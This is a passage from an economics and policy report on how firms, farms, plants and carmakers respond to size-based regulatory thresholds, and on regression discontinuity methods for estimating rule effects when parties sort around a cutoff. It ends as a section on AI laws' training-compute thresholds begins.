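Garicano and colleagues start from a model in which better managers run larger firms. Without the rules, firm sizes would follow a power law, so the logarithm of the number of firms plotted against the logarithm of firm size would be a straight line. A fixed cost at 50 workers would add a peak and a gap to that line. A cost for each worker would also shrink every firm above the cutoff by the same proportion, which would lower the whole line beyond 50. They therefore estimate the cost per worker from the shortage of firms that persists at larger sizes.

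For manufacturers in 2000, they estimate that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The fixed part of the cost came out negative, at −0.94 of one worker's annual wage. One explanation they offer is that the records firms must compile also help them organize their work. In units of one worker's annual wage, the yearly cost for a firm with n employees is

cost = 0.023n − 0.941

At 50 employees, that is about a fifth of one wage.

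Gourio and Roys estimate instead that firms pay most of the cost the first time they reach 50 employees, because a manager doesn't have to learn the rules or set up the committees again. They put the one-off cost at about one worker's annual wage and the continuing cost at 0.04 percent of payroll.

| Employees | Yearly cost, Garicano and colleagues | Yearly cost, Gourio and Roys |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 wages | 0.02 wages |
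| 100 | 1.36 wages | 0.04 wages |
| 500 | 10.56 wages | 0.20 wages |

For a firm with just over 50 employees, the two estimates differ by about a fifth of one worker's annual wage per year, and Gourio and Roys's one-off charge partly offsets that difference. For a firm with 500 employees, the difference is more than ten workers' wages every year. Because large firms employ so many people, this difference greatly affects the national total.

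Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss from the rules at 3.4 percent of GDP. Gourio and Roys estimate that removing the rules would raise output by about 0.3 percent if the number of firms stayed the same. If the number of firms could adjust, they estimate a gain of 0.02 to 0.03 percent after subtracting the costs of starting firms. None of these estimates accounts for benefits the rules might have for society, such as fewer accidents.

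Gourio and Roys compare their results with a 2013 version of Garicano and colleagues' paper and attribute much of the difference to the part of the size distribution each model was fitted to. They fitted their model to the drop around 50 employees, while Garicano and colleagues fitted theirs to the whole distribution. The Garicano model may therefore count departures from a power law as a tax even when they have an unrelated cause. The choice between a one-off and a yearly cost matters less, since Gourio and Roys still find a much smaller tax than Garicano and colleagues do when they leave the one-off cost out.

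The teams also treat wages differently. Garicano and colleagues calculate that if French wages could fall freely, workers would bear much of the cost through lower pay, and the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP. Nearly all of that loss is the money and time firms spend on complying, which the researchers count as waste. The output lost because workers are in the wrong firms is only 0.02 percent. The total loss rises to 3.4 percent when the researchers assume that wages adjust by only 70 percent of the amount needed, which they think is realistic for France. About 140,000 jobs disappear in that case. More than half of the headline 3.4 percent therefore comes from the wage assumption rather than from the number of firms with 49 workers.

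Their tax estimate also depends on how quickly a firm's efficiency declines as it grows, a rate they took from other research. Plausible rates give tax estimates from 0.7 to 5.9 percent.

It is easier to check whether firms pay the cost once or every year, because a one-off cost should not deter a firm that has already paid it. Gourio and Roys found 2.40 times as many firms with 49 employees as with 50, but the ratio was only 1.47 among firms that had once had more than 55. Garicano and colleagues reply that firms recently above the threshold were still unusually likely to remain at exactly 49, which a purely one-off cost would not explain. Both findings fit a cost that is partly one-off and partly continuing, but they do not show how large the continuing part is for a firm with 500 employees.

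### Firms with more employees than they reported

Both teams relied mainly on the number of employees that firms reported on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared those figures with social security records, which list every job because they determine workers' pensions and other benefits. They used the records from 2002 to 2015 to recalculate each firm's size according to the definition on the tax form. With the recalculated sizes, the peak at 49 employees disappeared, and the number of firms changed fairly smoothly around 50.

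Careless counting explains some of the mismatch between the two sources. Even far from the cutoff, about half of firms reported fewer employees than the social security records implied. But the share rose to about 70 percent near 50 employees, and firms there were especially likely to leave out just enough employees to report 49: one if they had 50, two if they had 51, and so on. The pattern was still visible among firms that left out more than 20. Random mistakes in the social security data would also produce a spike in firms with 48 employees that seemed to report one too many, but Askenazy and colleagues found none.

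Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to matter much, because employers who lie to the tax or social security authorities risk heavy fines and prison. Askenazy and colleagues point out that the head count on the tax return generally had no effect on the tax a firm owed, so the tax authorities did not check it. The main labor rules legally depended on a different figure, the number of full-time-equivalent workers, which counts two half-time jobs as one. Staff and outside unions could not obtain the details of every contract needed to calculate that figure, but they could look up the declared head count, because many firms' accounts were public.

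In practice, whether a firm followed the rules seems to have depended on its declared size. The share of firms with a works council, or at least a reported election for one, jumped from about 25 percent to 60 percent at a declared size of 50. It did not jump at 50 full-time-equivalent workers, the legal threshold. Even among firms with about 70 full-time-equivalent workers, more than half had not reported an election.

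This undermines the estimates in two ways. An owner who employs 52 people and reports 49 has not reduced production, so the output loss estimated for that firm never happened. And if firms with far more than 50 employees also ignored the rules, many of them did not pay the continuing cost included in the models. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the true cost to the economy may be smaller than some earlier estimates, but they do not calculate a new estimate.

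Some of the other evidence for real shrinkage is also weaker if firms understate their head counts. Garicano and colleagues found unusually high investment per worker just below the cutoff, and Gourio and Roys found the same for output per worker. They took this as a sign that firms were employing too few people, but dividing investment or output by an understated head count would produce a similar pattern.

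But under-reporting may not explain the whole distortion. Garicano and colleagues got similar estimates of the tax when they repeated their analysis with social security data. The break at 50 was less clear in those data, but the tax estimate depends mostly on the lasting shortage of larger firms and only slightly on the peak. The two teams measured firm size differently and disagree about whether the social security records show a break.

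Using firms' accounts, Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring just over 50 employees made about €1,100 less profit per employee than firms declaring 40 to 49, or about €55,000 per firm. They attribute roughly €40,000 of this to works councils and profit-sharing. Garicano and colleagues' formula, at the average wage they use, gives a yearly cost of only about €6,700 for a firm of 50. The profit gap doesn't cleanly measure the rules' effect, because firms partly chose which size to declare and may have moved profits between years. Still, the gap suggests that the rules can be expensive for a firm's owners without costing the country nearly as much, because profit-sharing moves money from owners to workers.

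### Patents, growth and firms far above the line

A firm can stay below a size cutoff by declining opportunities to grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) looked for evidence of this in the patents of 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were more likely to hold a patent, but the share of firms with a patent dipped just below 50 employees. Above 50, the share rose with firm size again, but more slowly than it had before the dip.

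The dip could reflect other differences between firms, so they also tested how firms responded to new demand. They calculated how much each exporter's foreign markets had grown, based on the products it sold at the start and the countries it sold them to. A French firm that already sold cars to China, for example, benefited from the later boom there regardless of its own efforts. Growth of 10 percent in a firm's market raised its patenting by about 1.1 percent on average two years later. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded significantly less, and their estimated response was negative.

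Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules reduced total French innovation by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual economic growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from firms well above 50 employees, which patent less in the model because the rules reduce the profit from growing. The estimate therefore depends on whether the rules caused the slower rise in patenting above 50. They found no similar change of slope in US or British data, which supports their interpretation. They also found that the rules discouraged minor improvements but not important inventions, perhaps because important inventions promise enough growth to take a firm well past the cutoff.

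These results also rely on declared size. Under-reporting alone would probably not create the dip, because it moves larger firms, which patent more, into the group just below 50 employees, but it does make the explanation less certain. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 48 or 49 employees actually added about as many workers over the next year as firms declaring slightly more than 50. Firms that under-reported were also almost as likely as others to be above the cutoff ten years later, so many seem to have delayed being subject to the rules without delaying their growth.

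Finland provides better evidence of slower growth because its government abolished a cutoff, which let researchers observe what happened afterward. From 1973 to 2009, Finnish firms paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if the yearly depreciation of their equipment and buildings exceeded a set amount, most recently €50,500. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that the cutoff reduced the number of firms above it by 18 percent. The shortage extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the cutoff.

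Their explanation is that small delays accumulate. A firm that holds back this year starts next year smaller, and so it is also less likely to become very large later. In the simplest version of their model, a small firm becomes large in a given year with probability q, and a large firm becomes small with probability h. If the cutoff deters a share p of the firms that would have crossed, the share of firms that are large settles at

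(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + h)

Suppose q and h are both 10 percent. Without a cutoff, half of all firms would be large. If the cutoff deters a fifth of the firms about to cross it, the share falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or 44 percent. Although only 2 in every 100 small firms hold back each year, the number of large firms eventually falls by 11 percent.

Jysmä and colleagues used data from before the reform to predict how Finnish firm sizes would look without the tax, and the sizes observed after the reform closely matched the prediction. They also estimate that the cutoff lowered affected firms' employment, capital and output by about 10 percent. A bunching estimate based only on firms near the cutoff would miss nearly all of this effect.

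The same process could explain some of the lasting shortage of French firms above 50 employees. If so, Garicano and colleagues' model would wrongly attribute the accumulated effect of firms hesitating at the cutoff to a tax that firms with 500 employees still pay.

### Hog farms at 2,500 head

Hog farms sometimes produce more manure than nearby crops can absorb, and rain washes the surplus into rivers. In 2003, the EPA tightened its rules for US farms with at least 2,500 hogs weighing 55 pounds or more. These farms had to apply for a permit and limit the manure they spread to what the soil and crops could use. *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (Sneeringer and Key, 2010) explains that some would have to rent more land or haul manure away.

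The cutoff of 2,500 hogs was the same before and after 2003, but crossing it became more expensive, so the earlier distribution of farm sizes can serve as the counterfactual. Sneeringer and Key's *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (2012) compares the national farm censuses of 2002 and 2007, using farms that only fatten hogs for market. In 2002, the number of farms varied smoothly with herd size around the cutoff, but by 2007 there was a sharp break there, even though farms in general had been getting larger.

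An estimated 8 percent of the potentially regulated hog farms near the cutoff avoided the rule by staying just below it, and in some states the figure was as high as 23 percent. In an early draft of the research, the clearest signs of avoidance were in Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri and North Carolina. The 8 percent is a share of farms near the cutoff, not of all large hog farms.

Most of the avoidance came from new farms that opened just below the cutoff, according to the abstract of the full article, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011). This makes sense because a farmer with barns for 3,000 hogs loses money by leaving them partly empty, whereas one who has not built yet can order smaller barns. Sneeringer and Key's census data end four years after the rule, before the older farms had been replaced, so the data probably show only part of the eventual response.

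In *Size-based regulation and water quality*, Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025) studied whether the same rules made rivers cleaner. They linked Iowa's regulatory records of livestock farms to readings from downstream water monitors and estimated how the 2003 rules changed pollution downstream of farms of different sizes. Ammonia concentrations downstream of large hog farms fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. The drop was largest in months of heavy rain, which is consistent with farms spilling less manure and losing less of it from fields. They found little or no improvement in phosphorus or in dissolved oxygen, which fish need.

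However, pollution rose downstream of the mid-sized farms that the new rules exempted. These farms were also becoming more numerous relative to large ones, and Chen and colleagues estimate that the rules had little discernible effect on Iowa's overall water quality. Kaplow warned of this kind of outcome, in which an exemption shifts harmful activity toward those it exempts. Avoidance may not have caused all of the increase, though. Mid-sized farms may have become more common for other reasons, and the farms Sneeringer and Key counted as avoiding the rule were a small minority even near the size cutoff.

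The increase also shows how comparing regulated and exempt farms could mislead. Suppose that ammonia fell by 7 points downstream of large farms and rose by 3 points downstream of mid-sized ones, partly because some hogs had moved from one to the other. A researcher who used the mid-sized farms as the control group would credit the rule with a 10-point improvement, although the overall improvement in the river would be much smaller and possibly zero.

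### Permit limits and car ratings

US air pollution law lets a plant openly choose which side of a cutoff it falls on. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant with the potential to emit 100 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year is generally a "major source" and needs a more demanding operating permit. For hazardous pollutants such as benzene, the cutoffs are 10 tons a year of any one or 25 tons combined, and crossing either usually brings stricter control standards as well.

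"Potential to emit" means what the plant would release if it ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year, unless an enforceable limit prevents that. The owner can therefore ask for a limit. Suppose a boiler would emit 150 tons a year if it never stopped. With a permit that allows only 5,000 hours of operation, its potential to emit becomes

150 × 5,000 / 8,760 = 86 tons

and the plant is no longer a major source. Regulators call it a "synthetic minor" source, because only the limit keeps it below the line.

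How much the limit reduces emissions depends on how long the boiler would have run without it. If the owner had planned on 7,000 hours, emissions fall from 120 tons to 86. If the owner had planned on 4,000, the boiler emits 68 tons either way, and the limit changes only its legal status. A cluster of permits just under 100 tons would therefore show that owners wanted to avoid major-source status, but not that they cut pollution.

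The US gas guzzler tax applies to cars but not to pickups or sport utility vehicles. Cars rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more are exempt, but a maker owes $1,000 for every car it sells with a rating of 22.4, and the tax rises in further steps to $7,700 for the least efficient models. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car Notches*, found that ratings clustered just on the lower-tax side of the steps, with fewer than expected just on the other side. Carmakers could evidently adjust a model's fuel economy to within about a tenth of a mile per gallon.

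Such adjustments can be real and still save very little fuel. Over 100,000 miles, a car that gets 22.5 miles per gallon uses about 20 gallons less than one that gets 22.4. The government gives up $1,000 in tax at that step, or about $50 per gallon saved. It offers nothing for raising a car from 22.5 to 23.4, which would save about 170 gallons.

### Which responses reduce harm

The same bunching may appear in the data whether parties changed what they do or only how the law counts it. The cases above include at least five responses to thresholds, with different consequences.

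| Response | Evidence | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | Cars improved to reach a tax step; plants that run for fewer hours | Falls, sometimes by very little |
| Slower growth | Finnish firms; some French firms, though this is disputed | Stays lower while the firm stays small, unless rivals expand |
| Entry below the line | New hog farms | Lower than at a larger unregulated farm, but not always lower than at a larger regulated one |
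| Splitting into smaller legal units | Possibly some French business groups | Unchanged |
| Misreporting | French firms that declared 49 employees | Unchanged |

The evidence for splitting is the thinnest. Garicano and colleagues found the drop at 50 employees among independent French firms as well as subsidiaries, so splitting cannot be the main cause. But the drop was smaller when they counted employees across whole corporate groups, which suggests that some owners had divided a business to keep each part below 50. Splitting a farm does little to reduce pollution, since two adjacent farms with 2,400 hogs each and the same owner pollute about as much as one farm with 4,800.

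Even a real reduction in size helps only if the harm depends on size. A farm with fewer hogs produces less manure. But French labor law is meant to give workers a voice and safer conditions, and workers at a firm that stays at 49 employees get neither a works council nor a safety committee, whether the firm actually limited its size or misreported it.

The effect of avoiding a rule on pollution should be compared with the effect of complying with it. Suppose a farmer planned to raise 2,600 hogs, and that following the rule would cut pollution per hog by 7 percent. If each unregulated hog produces one unit of pollution, the farm would produce 2,600 units without the rule and 2,418 with it. If the farmer stops at 2,499 hogs to avoid the rule, pollution falls by 101 units, a little over half of the 182-unit reduction from compliance. If another exempt farm then raises the other 101 hogs, total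 pollution returns to 2,600 units.

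## What can be estimated when parties choose their side of the cutoff

A farmer who stops at 2,499 hogs to avoid the manure rule joins the exempt farms that a researcher would compare with regulated ones. This can bias the comparison in either direction, depending on which farmers avoid the rule.

### How sorting biases the estimate

Suppose a safety rule applies to firms above a certain size. Of the 130 firms just below the cutoff, 26 (20 percent) had a serious incident last year. Of the 100 firms just above it, 12 (12 percent) had one. The RD estimate, if sorting is ignored, is that the rule cut incidents by 8 percentage points. But suppose 30 of the 130 firms are sorters, meaning they would keep themselves below the cutoff even if their natural size were slightly above it.

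The firms that stay above the line may be the more careful ones. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, gives the example of a US civil rights law that covers employers with at least 15 workers. An owner who wants to discriminate and would otherwise employ 15 to 17 people can stop at 14. Employers just above the cutoff would then discriminate less than those below it even if the law had no effect. In the safety example, the firms that moved below the line might be careless ones that had 14 of the 26 incidents there. The other 100 firms below the line had 12 incidents, the same number as the 100 firms above it. In that case, the rule would have had no effect on safety.

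Careful firms may instead be the ones that drop below the line, because they would otherwise bear the full cost of complying. Firms that would ignore the rule have little reason to shrink. If the firms that dropped below the line are careful and had only one incident among them, the other 100 firms below the line had 25. In that case the rule cut the incident rate by 13 points, and RD understates its benefit.

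| | Careful firms stay above | Careful firms drop below |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents among sorters | 14 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Incidents among other firms below the cutoff | 12 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Incidents among all firms below the cutoff | 26 of 130 | 26 of 130 |
| Incidents among firms above the cutoff | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| RD estimate | −8 points | −8 points |
| True effect | 0 | −13 points |

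The researcher sees the same totals in both cases, and a better bandwidth or a larger sample would not distinguish them.

Sorting can bias an RD even if nobody can set the exact value of the running variable. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that it is enough for parties to act after learning which side they are on. If only students who fail an exam can retake it, some of them move above the pass mark and nobody moves down, although no student controls the new score. A regulator creates the same problem if it accepts new measurements only from plants that exceeded a limit.

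### Tests for sorting, and their limits

McCrary's density test looks for the surplus of cases that sorting would leave on one side. The researcher counts the cases in narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff, and fits a line through the counts on each side. The test statistic compares the heights of the two lines at the cutoff:

θ = ln(density just above) − ln(density just below)

Without sorting, θ should be close to zero. McCrary found no clear jump in the results of US House elections from 1900 to 1990, which candidates cannot control precisely. He did find a strong jump in House roll-call votes, where members can bargain in advance. A newer version of the test, by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma, requires choosing a bandwidth but not a bin width. According to Cattaneo and Titiunik, it is also more reliable near the cutoff.

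The test needs a lot of data. If cases are evenly spread within the bandwidth on each side, McCrary's standard error simplifies to

√(4.8 × (1/cases above + 1/cases below))

A simple comparison of two counts would have a 1 in place of the 4.8. The test is less precise than that comparison because it estimates the density at the edge of each group. A result is significant at the usual 5 percent level if θ is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

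| Firms below and above | θ | Standard error | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 10 | −0.26 | 0.92 | 0.3 |
| 130 and 100 | −0.26 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| 1,300 and 1,000 | −0.26 | 0.09 | 2.8 |

All three rows have the same 30 percent surplus below the cutoff, but the test detects it only in the last row. With 230 firms, the 95 percent interval for the density below the cutoff runs from 27 percent lower than the density above it to 130 percent higher.

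Cattaneo and Titiunik describe an exact binomial test for small samples. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each case near the cutoff were equally likely to fall on either side. If five firms stop just below a cutoff and none is just above it, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, so even the most uneven split possible among five firms is not significant at the usual 5% level.

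Researchers often treat an insignificant density test as evidence that nobody sorted. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, ran 45 density tests on data from 36 published RD studies. In over 44 percent of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50 percent upward jump in density at the cutoff. Fitzgerald recommends equivalence tests, which assume the jump is large unless the data show otherwise. A small sample then fails the test instead of passing it. Hartman (2020), in *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, develops the same idea for RD more generally.

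Parties can sort in both directions across a cutoff and still leave the density smooth, even in a large sample. McCrary imagines teachers who know which students summer school would help and which it would harm. They mark some of the first group down so that they have to attend, and mark an equal number of the second group up so that they don't. The density stays smooth, but an RD estimate would show a benefit even if summer school does nothing for the average student. Firms could sort in both directions if crossing a cutoff brought both a burden and a privilege, such as eligibility for public contracts. Ishihara and Sawada prove that if harmful sorting can go only one way, a smooth density confirms the design. That assumption is reasonable for a rule that every party would rather avoid, but the test still requires enough cases to tell whether the density is smooth.

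The other standard check tests for jumps at the cutoff in characteristics fixed before the rule. It can detect sorting only on recorded characteristics, so it can miss sorting on unrecorded ones, such as how careful a manager is. It can also miss large differences when there are few firms. With 13 firms below the cutoff and 10 above, the shares of unionized firms would have to differ by about 41 percentage points for a simple comparison to find a significant difference. Ishihara and Sawada consider these checks less informative about sorting than the density test and advise against running too many of them.

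### Leaving out the cases next to the cutoff

If only the firms nearest the cutoff chose their side of it, a researcher can drop them, as in the doughnut design for mismeasured running variables. This assumes that no firms outside the dropped range chose their side, and that the trends outside that range would have continued through it.

Both are demanding at a notch. In the earlier model of a rule that starts at 50 employees, firms that would have grown to 61 stopped at 49. The researcher would have to drop every firm with 49 to 61 employees and guess outcomes at 50 employees from firms at least a fifth larger.

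The gap also makes the estimate much noisier. If cases are evenly spread and weighted equally, dropping the quarter of the bandwidth nearest the cutoff on each side raises the standard error by about 76 percent, and dropping the nearest half almost quadruples it. *Donut Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Noack and Rothe, 2023) finds that researchers usually choose the gap by rule of thumb, with little formal guidance on how it affects bias and variance. The paper shows that confidence intervals that allow for the worst plausible bias remain accurate, and it provides a formal test of whether the estimates with and without the nearest cases differ by more than chance.

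Gerard, Rokkanen and Rothe (2020), in *Bounds on treatment effects in regression discontinuity designs*, raise the more basic objection that the doughnut estimate describes the firms that would be at the cutoff if nobody could sort, a group that may never exist. A doughnut is therefore more useful for detecting problems than for correcting them. If dropping a few firms changes the estimate a lot, something is wrong near the cutoff, but a stable estimate is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

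### Using values from before the announcement

Parties cannot sort in response to a rule they have not heard of. McCrary notes that announcing a program only when it starts is enough to prevent sorting. When legislators give more notice, a researcher can group parties by an earlier value of the running variable, as the study of the section 404 audit rule did with share values.

The earlier value must date from before anyone expected the rule, which may be well before its official announcement. It must affect later outcomes only through coverage, apart from trends that pass smoothly through the cutoff, and it must still predict who is covered. If crossing the cutoff in the old data raises the chance of coverage by 35 percentage points, the fuzzy formula divides both the estimated jump in outcomes and its noise by 0.35. The researcher then needs about eight times as many cases as in a sharp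 design for the same precision, since (1/0.35)² is about 8. If firms' values have since changed so much that the jump in coverage is only 10 points, the researcher needs 100 times as many.

This remedy does not work for parties that did not exist before the rule, such as the hog farms that opened just below the cutoff or an AI model that nobody has trained yet.

### Comparing the jumps before and after the rule

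A difference in discontinuities subtracts the jump at the cutoff before a rule from the jump after it, and can also account for sorting that began before the rule. Suppose a payroll tax already applied above the same cutoff as the safety rule, and careless firms had long stayed below it to avoid the tax. If incidents were 3 points lower just above the cutoff than just below it before the safety rule, and 8 points lower afterward, the estimated effect of the rule is −8 − (−3) = −5 points.

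The subtraction removes only sorting that predates the safety rule. If the rule drives more careless firms below the cutoff, they affect only the later jump, so the −5 still includes their effect. The method would have helped little with the hog rule, because there was hardly any bunching at its cutoff in 2002.

Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2024), in *Difference-in-Discontinuities*, formally state the method's assumptions and provide tests for one of them, along with ways to see how far the estimate would move if that assumption failed. They reanalyzed a 2016 study by Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano on relaxing fiscal rules for Italian towns, allowing for confounding that changed over time, and most of the study's main conclusions held up.

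Policymakers may want to know the total effect of a rule, including the effect of parties changing their side of the cutoff in response to it. *Treatment Effects in the Regression Discontinuity Model with Counterfactual Cutoff* (Liao, 2025) estimates this total for any proposed cutoff, also using Italian fiscal rules. The method needs one assumption about how outcomes would have changed over time without the rule and another about how the running variable would respond if the cutoff moved. The second assumption would be hard to check for a rule that has had only one cutoff.

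### Bounds on the effect

Gerard and colleagues accept that sorting happened and work out which effects are still possible. They divide the parties near a cutoff into sorters, which are always on the same side, and everyone else, for whom the usual RD assumptions hold. The others are about equally common just above and just below the line, so any surplus must consist of sorters. For a rule that parties try to avoid:

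share of sorters below = 1 − (density just above / density just below) = 1 − 100/130 = 23%

In the safety example, that means 30 of the 130 firms. Nobody knows which 30, but there are limits to how much they can matter. If sorters had all 26 incidents, the other 100 firms had none. If sorters had no incidents, the other 100 firms had 26. Without the sorters, the incident rate below the cutoff therefore lies between 0 and 26 percent. The rate above it is 12 percent, so the effect of the rule lies between

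12 − 26 = −14 points and 12 − 0 = +12 points

The rule may have prevented more than half of the incidents, caused all of them, or had any effect in between. This range includes the ordinary RD estimate of −8, but it also includes zero.

Much less sorting would be enough to leave the sign of the effect in doubt. If 110 firms were below the cutoff, 22 of them with incidents, 10 would be sorters. If all 10 had incidents, the rate among the other 100 would be 12 percent, the same as above the cutoff. Any surplus of more than 10 percent therefore leaves the sign unknown, even before allowing for sampling error. Gerard and colleagues use "breakdown point" for the level of sorting at which a conclusion fails, and recommend this kind of check in every RD study.

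Extra information can narrow the range. If there is good reason to think that sorters are at least as careful as other firms, the other firms' rate must be between 20 and 26 percent. The effect is then between −14 and −8 points, so the rule works. If sorters are at least as careless as other firms, the effect is between −8 and +12 points, and its sign is still unknown.

Gerard and colleagues also show how characteristics recorded before the rule can help. Suppose the firms belong to two industries:

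| Industry | Firms below | Incidents below | Firms above | Sorters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehousing | 80 | 4 | 50 | 30 |
| Construction | 50 | 22 | 50 | 0 |

The sorters are all in warehousing, where there were only four incidents. The other 100 firms below the cutoff therefore had all 22 incidents in construction and at most 26 in total. With 12 incidents above the cutoff, the effect lies between −14 and −10 points. But the researcher now has to estimate the surplus separately in each industry, which takes more data.

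Gerard and colleagues applied the bounds to unemployment insurance in Brazil, where workers could claim benefits again only if at least 16 months had passed between layoffs. Some layoffs seem to have been timed to meet this condition, and sorters made up an estimated 6.4 percent of the workers just past the cutoff. An estimate that ignores sorting is that eligibility lengthened the average time without a formal job by 61.9 days over two years. The bounds, which allow for sorting, run from 31.4 to 80.9 days. Eligibility clearly had an effect, but even in a sample of over 100,000 workers, a small share of sorters left its size uncertain by a factor of more than two.

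The bounds apply only to parties that do not sort. Those parties are relevant to a legislature considering a small change to a cutoff, because the parties that sort would presumably move with the cutoff. The bounds also assume that all parties that sort choose the same side. Ishihara and Sawada derive more general bounds that cover parties that act only after learning which side they are on.

When the running variable is a whole number, such as a head count, researchers disagree about whom to count as a sorter. Rosenman and Rajkumar (2019), in *Optimized Partial Identification Bounds for Regression Discontinuity Designs with Manipulation*, estimate the counterfactual distribution as a bunching study would and count only the parties that moved. In the earlier bunching example, the curve predicted 100 firms with 49 employees and 100 with 50, but the actual numbers were 160 and 70. Their method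 counts 60 of the firms at 49 as sorters (160 − 100), while the formula from Gerard and colleagues counts 90 (160 − 70). The extra 30 would have had 49 employees even without the threshold, but would have stayed below 50 if they had been about to reach it.

The larger count is safer when comparing firms at the cutoff. The 70 firms left at 50 are those willing to cross, so they should be compared only with similar firms at 49. Rosenman and Rajkumar assume that the number of non-sorters changes smoothly with size, but in this example it would fall from 100 to 70 in a single step.

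### Designs a regulator can build in

All these remedies try to recover information lost to sorting. A regulator who plans for evaluation from the start can preserve that information, most directly by adding a lottery near the cutoff.

In a tie-breaker design, an agency always audits firms well above the cutoff, never audits firms well below it, and chooses at random among those in between. If the cutoff is a risk score of 100, it might audit every firm above 120 and a random half of those between 80 and 120. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) describes a Nebraska program that gave student aid to the top-ranked students, gave none to the bottom-ranked, and held a lottery for those in the middle.

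Firms still have a reason to sort, but only at the edges of the band. A firm that drops from 121 to 119 cuts its chance of an audit from 100 to 50 percent. Within the band, audits are random, so careful and careless firms are equally likely to be audited. Sorting therefore changes which firms the study describes but doesn't bias the comparison between audited and unaudited firms. The incentive at each edge is also weaker. In the earlier notch model, firms that would otherwise be up to 22 percent above the line stop at it, and halving the expected cost of crossing reduces that range to 15 percent.

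Owen and Varian calculate how much a wider band helps. Their main model assumes that half of all cases get the treatment and that outcomes follow a straight line in each group. If Δ is the share of cases in the lottery, precision relative to an ordinary RD is

1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

A lottery also has a drawback, because some treatments go to cases that need them less. The model implies that the agency loses a share Δ² of the benefit it would get from treating the highest-ranked cases instead of choosing at random.

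| Share of cases in the lottery | Precision relative to RD | Benefit of targeting lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | None |
| 20% | 1.2 | 4% |
| 50% | 2.3 | 25% |
| All | 4.0 | All |

A precision of 4 means an experiment needs only a quarter as many cases as an RD. A narrow band therefore has only a small downside, but it improves precision only modestly. Its main advantage for regulation is that it protects against sorting, which this model leaves out. Many agencies can audit far fewer than half of the firms they oversee. When so few can be treated, *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) finds strong advantages in departing from the usual three treatment probabilities of 0, 50 and 100 percent.

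An agency can also make it harder for parties to choose their side by calculating the cutoff from data it already holds. The US government chose the Head Start counties this way, using 1960 poverty rates that counties could no longer change, and OSHA set its injury cutoffs in a similar way. This protection weakens if the cutoff barely moves from year to year, as it did for OSHA's manufacturing cutoff.

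Estimates are also more reliable when parties can influence the running variable but not set it exactly, as when a rule depends on a measurement that contains random error. *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* uses this error to estimate both the effect at the current cutoff and the effect of realistic changes to the rule.

None of this helps if the agency records outcomes differently on the two sides. Suppose 12 percent of firms have incidents whether or not the rule applies. If regulated firms report all their incidents and exempt firms report 60 percent, the recorded rates are 12 and 7.2 percent, and a rule with no effect appears to increase incidents. Ishihara and Sawada found a similar problem in a study of Romanian high schools, where the outcome was the grade in a later exam that not every student took. In towns with only two schools, the original conclusions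 no longer held once the two researchers accounted for the missing grades. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring the same short incident report from every firm within some distance of the cutoff.

### Objections to these designs

A lottery gives similar firms the same chance of inspection, although two identical firms may get different treatment by luck. An ordinary cutoff also separates nearly identical firms, and it favors those that can afford to adjust their position. When an agency has too few inspectors to visit every eligible firm, some will escape inspection under any system. OSHA used a lottery for years to choose sites from its inspection lists.

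The harm to third parties is a more serious objection. If the agency skips a dangerous plant because of the lottery, the plant's workers bear the risk. Owen and Varian weigh this loss against the value of the information, for example by choosing the narrowest band that gives enough precision. An agency can also keep the most dangerous plants out of the lottery and still investigate complaints and accidents everywhere. If it moves audits within the band without reducing their number, some plants lose protection and others gain it. The case for a lottery is strongest where the agency does not know whether its audits work, because it then cannot be sure that skipping one does harm.

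Lawyers may object that a lottery or a cutoff calculated afterward seems to prevent people from knowing their duties in advance. This objection is strong when a lottery assigns the duties themselves, but weaker when it assigns only audits, because every firm can then have the same published duties while chance decides whose compliance the agency checks. Such a study measures the effect of audits, not of the duties. To study the duties, a regulator can use last year's data to decide who must comply next year and notify those firms before the obligation begins.

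An agency may also lack the legal power to treat similar firms differently without a reason related to the purpose of the law. Whether evaluation counts as such a reason depends on the statute and the courts. Legislators can reduce the doubt by authorizing the lottery in the statute, limiting how long it lasts, and requiring the agency to publish the procedure and keep a record of each draw.

Exempt firms may resent having to report incidents, since the exemption was meant to spare them paperwork. Using a short form and requiring it only from firms near the cutoff reduces the burden. But reporting can make managers more careful, and if it does, a comparison at the cutoff measures only the added effect of the rule's other requirements.

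## How AI laws use training compute to assign duties

As of December 2026, the European Union and California use training compute to decide which AI developers have extra duties, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. None of these laws assigns duties at random near its cutoff, so a researcher would have to use the cutoffs legislators set.

| Line | What changes above it | Regulated unit | Type of cutoff |
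|---|---|---|---|
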